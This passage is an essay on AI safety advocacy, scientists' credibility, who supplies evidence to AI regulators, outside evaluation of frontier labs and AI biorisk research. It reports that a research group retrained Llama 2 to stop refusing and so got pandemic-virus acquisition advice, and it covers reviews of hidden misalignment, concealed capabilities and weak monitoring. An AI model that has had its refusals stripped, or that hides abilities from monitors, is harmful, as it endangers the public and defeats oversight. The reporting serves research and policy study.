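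Signing a statement also takes less commitment than voting. ControlAI's supporters agree with its *Campaign Statement* that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. The word "would" expresses much more certainty than the evidence on loss of control supports.

ControlAI advised on an amendment, backed by MPs from several parties, that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Such bills rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Lawmakers also had reasons besides ControlAI's work to take an interest. A House of Lords Library briefing, prepared for a question about loss of control, cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's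 domestic intelligence agency. To measure ControlAI's effect, someone would have to compare lawmakers it briefed with similar ones it did not.

The best precedent for this kind of campaign is probably Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. From 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs asking for a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months later, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. The Big Ask had far more supporters than ControlAI has, and most people already accepted that climate change was happening.

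### Money on both sides

Leading the Future spends money on elections to oppose AI regulation, and campaigners for regulation also spend on elections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, has ties to Public First, a network of political funds.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 with the support of many people in AI safety, and the AI industry openly campaigned against him. He lost by four points. A commenter on Segerie's essay had expected him to lose by 10 to 15 and concluded that the attacks had backfired. One person's wrong forecast of one election is weak evidence that they did, and Bores's loss may lead other candidates to avoid the subject of AI.

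In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, Anton Leicht worries more about spending by his own side. Employees of AI companies will soon become very rich as the companies go public, and many will want to spend money on AI safety. Leicht expects that if all the money goes to a few organisations with the same strategy, it will unite opponents and make voters suspicious.

Leicht's example is a draft federal bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the strongest state safety rules into federal law but overridden many other state laws on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the safety rules and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft but admits that it would probably have failed anyway. He fears that politicians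 who want to try new approaches to AI safety will now expect to face attack advertisements if they do.

His remedy is a wider range of groups, so that donors can support politicians of different parties and disagree about tactics. This would make it harder for one organisation to decide what counts as pro-safety. But campaigners could still choose whichever argument frightens voters most, and voters learn nothing about the risks of frontier models from an advertisement about school shootings.

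### Expertise in AI and expertise in policy

A researcher can know how a model works without knowing which law would make it safer. Someone who has studied neural networks for years may be able to judge whether a model can deceive its monitors. But a coordinated slowdown also raises questions about antitrust, trade and treaty verification, and a famous scientist can easily sound just as authoritative on those.

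"Pacing the Frontier" largely avoids this problem. Its signatories know a great deal about the automation of AI research, and they left others to design the tools. The pause letter was more exposed to it because its signatories had to defend a specific remedy and duration.

Segerie also warns that good recommendations are hard to write and that a foolish one damages the credibility of the person who makes it. He would rather campaigners explained why they were worried, because officials who adopt a measure without understanding its purpose cannot defend it once it becomes inconvenient. But lawmakers eventually need a text to vote on, and the people best able to draft one may know little about AI. CAIP wrote complete model legislation, yet Williams lists technical expertise among the skills it lacked. A committee can get both technical and legal expertise by asking a researcher how a model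 might evade a test and a lawyer whether the bill would cover a model that did.

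## Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

One argument for researchers staying neutral is that people will trust a scientist less once she campaigns. Social scientists have been testing this since 2014, mostly with fictional climate scientists, and have found that the effect depends heavily on what the scientist campaigns for.

### Advocating a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans (Pacific Standard, *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*). Each participant read a short biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. In one version he reported only that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks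 and benefits of several policies, urged action without saying what kind, or called for limits on emissions from coal plants.

In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, one of Kotcher's co-authors wrote that none of these made Wilson noticeably less credible. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then "only slightly", according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. In Pielke's terms, people trusted him about as much when he was an issue advocate for limits on coal as when he was an honest broker.

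The experiment by Kotcher and colleagues (2017) could have missed a small loss of credibility. With about 200 people reading each version, it could reliably detect only a fall of roughly 0.28 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary; about two thirds usually lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Participants also saw only an advertisement for the interview, and they rated every version as more scientific than political. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

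The nuclear result suggested that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. Beall, Myers and colleagues tested this in *Controversy matters* (2017) with 2,453 American adults, who each read an extract from a newspaper article by Dr Wilson. He only described a danger in some versions, and in others he also proposed a law that was either widely acceptable or divisive. In the versions about flu, the acceptable law required restaurants and public buildings to post signs about hand-washing, and the divisive one required all Americans to get a flu shot every year.

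The table shows how each proposal changed his credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with an article that only gave information. It uses the corrected figures that Beall and colleagues published in 2019.

| Subject | Widely acceptable law | Divisive law |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | No clear change | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | No clear change | No clear change |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.30 | No clear change |

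Advocacy therefore helped Wilson more often than it hurt him. Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered his credibility by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and people who read that proposal were less inclined to believe that he wanted to inform or serve the public. Readers who thought he was trying to persuade them did not trust him less for it. Their trust depended much more on whether they thought he was following the evidence and serving the public.

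A Dutch experiment supports the same conclusion. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists*, gave 1,000 people either a neutral text or an advocacy text about greening gardens, and the advocacy text increased trust. But few people object to greener gardens, so this is weak evidence about how people would respond to a scientist who wants to ban something.

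### Supporting a candidate or party

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in Nature as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Biden supporters thought Nature slightly better informed (by 0.11) but no more impartial. Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with 37% of those who had read about the design. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so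 those who declined the article turned down information that could have protected them.

Nature's endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in U.S. scientists in general, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. Nature gained almost nothing from the endorsement, because it barely changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

Trust in Nature's knowledge fell by a surprisingly small amount on average, about 0.27 standard deviations when the two groups are weighted by their numbers in the sample. That is almost exactly Dr Wilson's loss when he advocated compulsory flu shots. But nearly all of Nature's loss came from supporters of one party, and that partisan split matters more than the average for a scientist who needs votes from both parties. Kotcher's average probably does not hide a similar split, since conservatives trusted Wilson less than other people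 did whether or not he advocated anything.

Scientists can also lose trust by showing a political leaning without endorsing anyone. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that 44% of almost 98,000 U.S. academics on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five divisive issues between 2016 and 2022. They then showed 1,700 Americans invented profiles of scientists, with political posts based on real posts. Participants rated a strongly Republican scientist 39% less credible than a neutral one, and a strongly Democratic scientist 11% less credible. They rated moderate Republican and Democratic scientists 9% and 7% less credible, respectively. A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results.

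In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues found that an economist who only posted research on a politically charged subject could still lose credibility with readers whose views the research challenged. A researcher who publishes an alarming uplift study without making recommendations may therefore also lose some people's trust.

### What people say they want from scientists

In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, although about a quarter took no side on questions of this kind. Conservatives and people on the right were less supportive of scientists taking part in policymaking.

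This is good evidence that most people don't object to scientists campaigning in principle, but it doesn't show how they would react to a campaign they dislike. Someone can agree that scientists should advocate policies and still distrust a scientist who wants to make flu shots compulsory. Cologna and colleagues also warn that a small distrustful minority can matter a great deal if it includes people with power over policy.

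### Legislators, colleagues and long campaigns

None of these experiments tested legislators, whose trust matters most for a bill. The closest substitute is Alabrese and colleagues' survey of 135 journalists. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones, but Democratic scientists only 5% less, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Many of the journalists were liberal, so how much credibility scientists lose by taking sides probably depends on the audience.

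Legislators may also want different things from a scientist. A bill's sponsor benefits when an expert defends it in public, but doing so gives the bill's opponents a reason to dismiss her. Taking a public position does not always destroy a scientist's authority with politicians, since the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed took warnings of extinction more seriously after seeing which scientists had signed them. But those lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, so they may not be typical, and nobody tested how they would have responded to the same scientists if they had not signed a statement.

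Scientists also worry about their standing with each other. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats this as a separate concern because other scientists are the ones who can judge whether someone's work is objective. The 128 scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed expected political posts to hurt scientists' credibility with the public more than the experiments had found. They considered it more acceptable to give opinions within their own field than outside it. By that standard, it is more acceptable for a machine-learning researcher to explain how a model evades tests than to give opinions on antitrust law.

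Most of the experiments also measured reactions to a single message, minutes after people had read it. A career of campaigning could do more damage than one message, or less. Among Trump supporters, Nature's endorsement did two to three times as much harm with people who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as with those who were sure the journal had made one. Another warning from Geoffrey Hinton would surprise few people, so it might do little damage to his credibility, but those who dislike his campaigning may have stopped trusting him already.

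Studies of activist scientists give mixed results. In *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism*, 491 people judged a climate scientist who engaged in conventional activism to be slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who only communicated with the public, but no less persuasive. A second group of 636 made similar judgements about a scientist who had taken part in civil disobedience. For *Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025), more than 2,800 U.S. adults, according to Scimex's *Scientists protesting for the climate don't change much, study suggests*, read a newspaper article about a protest against offshore drilling. Environmental scientists lost no credibility when the article said scientists had joined or endorsed the protest, but their support did not turn readers against drilling. Perhaps people judge an individual who calls herself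 an activist more harshly than a profession some of whose members protest.

### How a scientist gives advice

A scientist can also limit the damage by recommending a policy without claiming that science requires it. Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, tested this in three German disputes, over closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves in residential areas. Participants read a news item quoting a scientist who either claimed that research proved a policy right (the "epistocrat") or presented the policy as one option and admitted that the research covered only part of the problem (the "honest broker"). They trusted the honest broker more, and the gain was largest among those who most opposed the advice.

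Both scientists argued for a particular policy, though, so Post and Bienzeisler's "honest broker" is closer to what Pielke would call an open issue advocate. Their result supports his complaint about stealth advocacy, but not the stronger view that researchers should recommend nothing.

The experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists may lose credibility by stating their values, depending partly on whether the audience shares those values and whether the scientist's own conclusion contradicts them. Researchers might still owe the public that information, but they can't count on people trusting them more for disclosing it.

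### Trust in AI scientists

In February 2025, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that U.S. adults trust AI scientists less than scientists in general, rating their trustworthiness at 2.97 out of 5, compared with 3.56. AI scientists scored worst on avoiding unintended consequences, at 2.33.

However, opinions of AI scientists were much less partisan. On a combined measure of 13 questions, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general, and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. AI researchers therefore have less trust than climate scientists, but taking sides could hurt them more because it could create a partisan divide that barely existed in early 2025. Two years of election spending and arguments with the White House may have widened that divide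 since.

There is very little research on how people respond to warnings about AI from different kinds of experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The attendees' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. These results suggest that campaigners can persuade newcomers who choose to attend, but the survey had no comparison group and did not ask whether people trusted the speakers more or less afterwards.

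No published experiment seems to have compared responses to the same AI warning from a professor, a company employee and a campaigner. This is a serious gap, because many AI experts work for, or receive money from, organisations with an interest in the outcome. Research that Beall and colleagues cite found that people trust university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, and trust speakers more when they argue against their own interests. It is unclear which finding applies to an AI company employee who calls for regulation. Some listeners will think she is risking her job and shares, while others will suspect her company wants rules that suit it.

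For now, other fields offer AI researchers only rough guidance. A researcher who supports a fairly uncontroversial measure, such as incident reporting, probably risks little public trust. Endorsing a candidate looks much riskier, so the people in AI safety who publicly backed Alex Bores for Congress may have lost credibility with voters of the other party. The effect of supporting licences for frontier models or a ban on superintelligence is harder to predict. Either could prove as divisive as compulsory flu shots or as harmless to credibility as a severe weather law.

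### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would have everyone read about the same worrying result from an uplift study, but vary who presents it and what they ask for. The speaker would be a publicly funded professor, a professor with a grant from an AI company, an employee of that company or a full-time campaigner. The speaker would either report only the result or also support incident reporting, call for licences or endorse a candidate for Congress.

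The researchers should ask participants whether they believe the finding as well as whether they like the speaker, because a legislator can dislike a campaigner and still accept her data. They could also offer participants the full study, as Zhang did with the vaccine articles. To test the effect of a long campaign, they could send some participants a new message from the same speaker every week for three months and then see how they respond to a finding they haven't seen before.

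This would need a large sample. Detecting a loss of a tenth of a standard deviation between two of the four requests takes about 1,600 people per request. Getting separate answers for Democrats and Republicans would bring the total to nearly 13,000. Testing whether campaigning damages a company employee's credibility more than a professor's would take even more. The researchers should also repeat a shorter version with state legislators and congressional staff. A few hundred replies would reveal only large effects, but Nature's loss of credibility among Trump supporters was large enough to show up in a sample of that size.

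## Who supplies the evidence, and whose interests shape it

Legislators and regulators see only some of the research on AI risks, and people with a stake in the outcome often decide which part they see. A campaign group may send an agency only the studies that support a ban, and a developer may withhold its most worrying test results. Interested parties can also overwhelm a regulator with the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it "information capture" when they gain control over the regulator's decisions this way.

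### Public comments on federal AI policy

Before making a rule, a U.S. agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines who supplies the evidence in such comments about AI.

Tran and colleagues chose 40 dockets from ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. They kept only 2,664 of the 13,698 comments in these dockets. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also dropped appended reports and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, such as one in which an animator and a small-business owner both accused AI companies of taking their work without consent. The results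 therefore describe long comments, mostly from organisations.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to extract the citations, and checked its output against 4,813 passages they had marked by hand in 101 comments. The model found between 81% and 90% of these passages, depending on their type, and about four in five of its extractions were correct. Errors of this size could not easily produce a twofold difference between groups, unless the model missed far more citations in one group's comments than in another's.

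Tran and colleagues then compared comments of equal length. The first column of figures below applies their ratios to the business average of four sources.

| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, compared with businesses | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | About 8 times as many | 40% |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 3.4 times | 14% |
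| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times | 16% |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | About the same | 2% |
| Business | 4.0 | | 16% |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times | |

They conclude that public comments alone give little support to fears of information capture by industry, because businesses did not overwhelm agencies with technical literature. They add that businesses cited so little evidence that it "conflicts deeply" with industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

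Both conclusions need some qualification. The business group includes companies of every kind, and few of its 709 comments can have come from developers of frontier models. A developer that describes its unpublished tests gives an agency information nobody else has, without citing anything. If it cites a technical report on its own website, the report may count as a website, the category that looks weakest. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying, testimony and election spending.

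The effect of the citations is also unknown. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not measure influence. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules on all subjects, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court.

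Organisations of all types commonly cited their own work. Of 779 commenters, 56% did so at least once, but 38 accounted for about 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. Some of them may simply write many long comments, but organisations still differed widely in how often they cited themselves after Tran and colleagues adjusted for length and the total number of citations. Some did so more than five times as often as a typical organisation of the same type.

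Tran and colleagues suggest that the risk of information capture comes from these few organisations, which repeatedly submit their own evidence, rather than from industry as a whole. That is plausible, but a group that ran the only experiment on a question has to cite itself. This risk is greater when nobody else has been able to repeat the work.

The paper also states that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but its figures show that universities did this far more often. When businesses cited research by their own staff, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. This difference is worth following up, but it rests on only 117 citations by businesses.

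### Many sources, one option

Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" and businesses issue advocates because the civil society groups cited every type of source at two to three times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

These labels go further than the evidence supports. Pielke's honest broker sets out a range of options, but Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment endorsed. A group that wants to prohibit superintelligence could cite forty papers and ten court cases and still discuss only prohibition, while a small company could compare licences, audits and liability fairly without citing anything.

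*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) compared two think-tank documents on the minimum wage, one from the left-leaning Urban Institute and one from the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on lost jobs. Of the 62 papers cited in total, only one appeared in both documents. Each document looks well researched, but a legislator who read only one would learn about only some of the effects.

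Someone could test the honest-broker claim by having readers code a sample of the 2,664 comments without knowing who wrote them. They would record how many options each comment describes, which one it favours, and whether it mentions any evidence against that option. Some civil society groups would probably pass, but many exist to campaign for a position and would have little reason to mention evidence against it.

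### What each party cites

The minimum wage documents fit a much wider pattern. Furnas and colleagues examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning, covering all areas of policy up to 2021. Only 5–6% of the scientific papers cited in these documents were cited by both sides. Many papers were cited only once and so could not have been cited by both, but even allowing for this, the figure would have been about 12–13% if party had made no difference. Among papers cited at least twice in Congress, both parties cited 31%, compared with an expected 59%.

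Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as Republican-controlled ones, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely as right-leaning ones. Differences in trust may partly explain this. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional staffers, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 96% of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Furnas and colleagues also suggest that scientists, who are mostly Democrats, may do more research on policies that the left favours.

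No one has separately counted either party's documents on AI. In a later study, the same team found that the two sides shared more research in economics and healthcare, and little on climate governance, race or gender. "The more political a topic, the more partisan the science seems to be," Furnas said in Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*. AI research might still avoid that divide, since opinions of AI scientists were barely partisan in early 2025. If it becomes as partisan as climate change, even a careful, neutral assessment could become evidence that only one party uses.

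### Research without peer review

Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, made up 41.9% of all citations to research in the AI comments, and Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference in this share between types of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5% later passed peer review, and some of the newer ones may still do so. In the documents Furnas and colleagues studied, preprints were only about 1–3% of the papers that only one side cited. Those documents are older and cover every subject, but the gap is so large that AI policy probably relies unusually heavily on unreviewed research.

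Tran and colleagues compare their figure with one from a 2025 study by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne, but the resemblance is misleading. Tran and colleagues describe that study as showing that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. An earlier version of the study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), counted academic papers about AI and policy and expressly excluded official policy documents. It also measured the share of papers that cited at least one preprint, so a paper with one preprint among a hundred references counted as much as a paper that cited only preprints.

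Their figures show how quickly academic citation habits changed. The share of U.S. papers on AI and policy that cite a preprint rose from 3% in 2015 to 50% in 2023, then fell to 38% in 2024. In Europe it rose from 5% in 2015 to 38% in 2024. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026) reports that the share across journals in general peaked at nearly one in five in 2021. The share for U.S. papers on AI and policy was already 44% that year.

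Regulators need to read preprints because peer review can take six months to two years. But an agency that relies on preprints has to do some of the reviewers' work itself, such as checking whether a sample was large enough and who paid for the study.

### How companies shape research

Citations show only the evidence that someone chose to publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can influence research long before it reaches a regulator, usually without falsifying anything. Most of its examples come from social media.

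A company can keep its own findings private. Four Meta employees alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual reality products, and they gave Congress documents to support the allegation. They said that staff had deleted evidence of harm and that lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

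A company can publish only its successes. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts in 2020. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no study in which Facebook described a measure that failed, although it has probably tried some. Publishing only successes can mislead readers because useless measures sometimes appear to work by chance. If a company tested 20 useless measures and accepted a 5% risk of a false positive each time, an average of one would appear to work.

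The design of a study can also favour a company by demanding more proof of harm than of benefit. In one internal study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers accepted any result with less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. A collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 election used a much stricter standard. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform, with a 1.5% probability of the result arising by chance. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised that probability to 7.6%, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, and the election study was probably right to use one.

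Finally, a company can fund academics who already agree with it, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". The academics may be completely honest, but the money helps them publish more and rise to senior positions, so their views become more prominent than they otherwise would.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those papers did not mention them. Some reviewers and editors also had undisclosed ties. Research with industry ties got more attention from policymakers and was less likely to examine the effects of a platform's overall design. This pattern could result from industrial selection, or simply from academics who study individual users finding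 it easier to get a company's help.

AI developers can shape the evidence in similar ways, since they choose which tests to run on a model, how intensively to test it and what to publish. Evidence that they misuse this power is thinner than for social media. In the best-known case, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation. The comparison with tobacco is weaker for AI because several developers publish alarming results about their own models. Disclosure laws would help with hidden test results but would do little to change which academics receive funding.

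### Philanthropic money

Much of the independent research on catastrophic AI risks depends on a few wealthy donors. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another major donor is Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype.

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics complained that the donors were directing Washington's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias. They also feared that the resulting rules, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the leading companies from competition. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, which makes this suspicion harder to dismiss.

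Philanthropists, like companies, can shape a field through industrial selection, by choosing which researchers to fund. A donor who believes that AI may kill everyone will tend to fund researchers who take that possibility seriously. If those researchers then write most of the papers on the subject, a legislator could mistake the donor's priorities for the settled view of the field.

But the comparison between philanthropic and industry funding has limits. A company usually loses money when research shows that its product is dangerous, while few donors gain anything comparable when research shows that AI is dangerous. Donors also fund work that companies would rather not see and that few governments used to fund. METR, for example, relies on donations, so it can assess a developer's models without charging the developer. No published study seems to compare the conclusions of philanthropically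 funded AI researchers with those of other researchers. Such a comparison would be more useful than further argument about the donors' motives.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

Anthropic leaves some evidence out of its public Risk Reports because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic therefore lets METR see material that the public cannot. Three METR reviews show how much depends on what the reviewers saw.

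| Review | What the reviewers saw | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research, February report | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low |
| Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The risk was probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| Automated AI research, August report | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

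The February conclusion comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It shows that METR was willing to contradict Anthropic in public.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the overall risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

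Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, so they could notice a weak argument but could not check whether Anthropic had described its tests accurately or left some out. Anthropic could also veto publication. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. However, a vetoed review may never become public, so published reviews alone cannot show how often outsiders disagree with a developer.

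METR had much better access for its November study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress.

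Data on unreleased models made a large difference to this result. Someone who looked only at public models could believe that progress had been steady apart from one jump, with Mythos. Mowshowitz writes that the internal models make this reading untenable. Outside researchers who had found no speed-up may have analysed their data correctly, but they lacked the data on internal models, which mattered most.

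Even so, readers cannot fully check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. By Mowshowitz's account, the redacted findings included an analysis of what might slow progress down. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing but must rely on METR's account of what it shows.

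Preparing data for outsiders can also reveal what a company has missed. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. No outside team could read that many, and Anthropic used Claude, the model under investigation, to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

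### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff, along with company computers and office space. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

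These terms address the main weakness of the October misalignment review, because the evaluators can now compare a report's claims with the company's records. However, they apply only to METR. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level still need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, is at that level for now.

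In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter a great deal if the evaluators find a problem in a model OpenAI is about to release.

Companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and not own shares in the company they assess. Yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should evaluate it. Accenture's staff may be capable of criticising Anthropic, but a harsh report could cost their employer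 far more than the evaluation fee.

METR doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't charge for its assessments. But it depends on Anthropic's willingness to keep giving it access, and an evaluator that expects to lose access may soften its criticism without being asked. A law could remove that pressure by guaranteeing access. It could also let a regulator read the unredacted reviews, so that someone outside METR and Anthropic could check the reasoning without exposing trade secrets.

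## How strong the evidence is on one risk: AI and biological weapons

Outsiders cannot check much of what developers know about their own models, but since 2023 researchers have publicly tested one catastrophic risk, that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies and governments have used the results, so this example shows what evidence people accept as enough in practice.

AI adds to the danger of biological weapons only if four things are true. A model has to be able to provide useful information. It has to help a novice more than search engines and other existing tools. The help has to work in a laboratory as well as on paper, and someone who wants to cause mass death has to use it. A study that disproved any one of these would be very reassuring, but confirming one would still leave the other three open.

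### Exercises without a comparison group

In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and his colleagues asked students with no scientific training to question chatbots about how to cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named four possible pathogens and given advice on obtaining them. Later that year, Esvelt's group invited people to put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The ordinary version usually refused to answer, but a version the group had retrained not to refuse gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain a pandemic virus.

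These exercises showed that models had relevant knowledge and that people could easily remove an open model's safeguards. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early sceptics thought chatbots could tell people nothing that search engines did not. Neither exercise could prove them wrong, because neither included a comparison group with only a search engine. In early 2024, a paper on open models by Kapoor, Bommasani and others made the same criticism and concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of such models.

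Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting a complete answer to a typed question and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". He may well be right, but measuring the difference requires a comparison group.

People still judge the risk from alarming chatbot answers alone. In April 2026, several biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies described such answers to The New York Times. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Relman's experience is a good reason to worry about what a novice might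 learn without knowing what to ask, but it does not show how much the same novice could have learned from a search engine.

### Comparing AI with the internet

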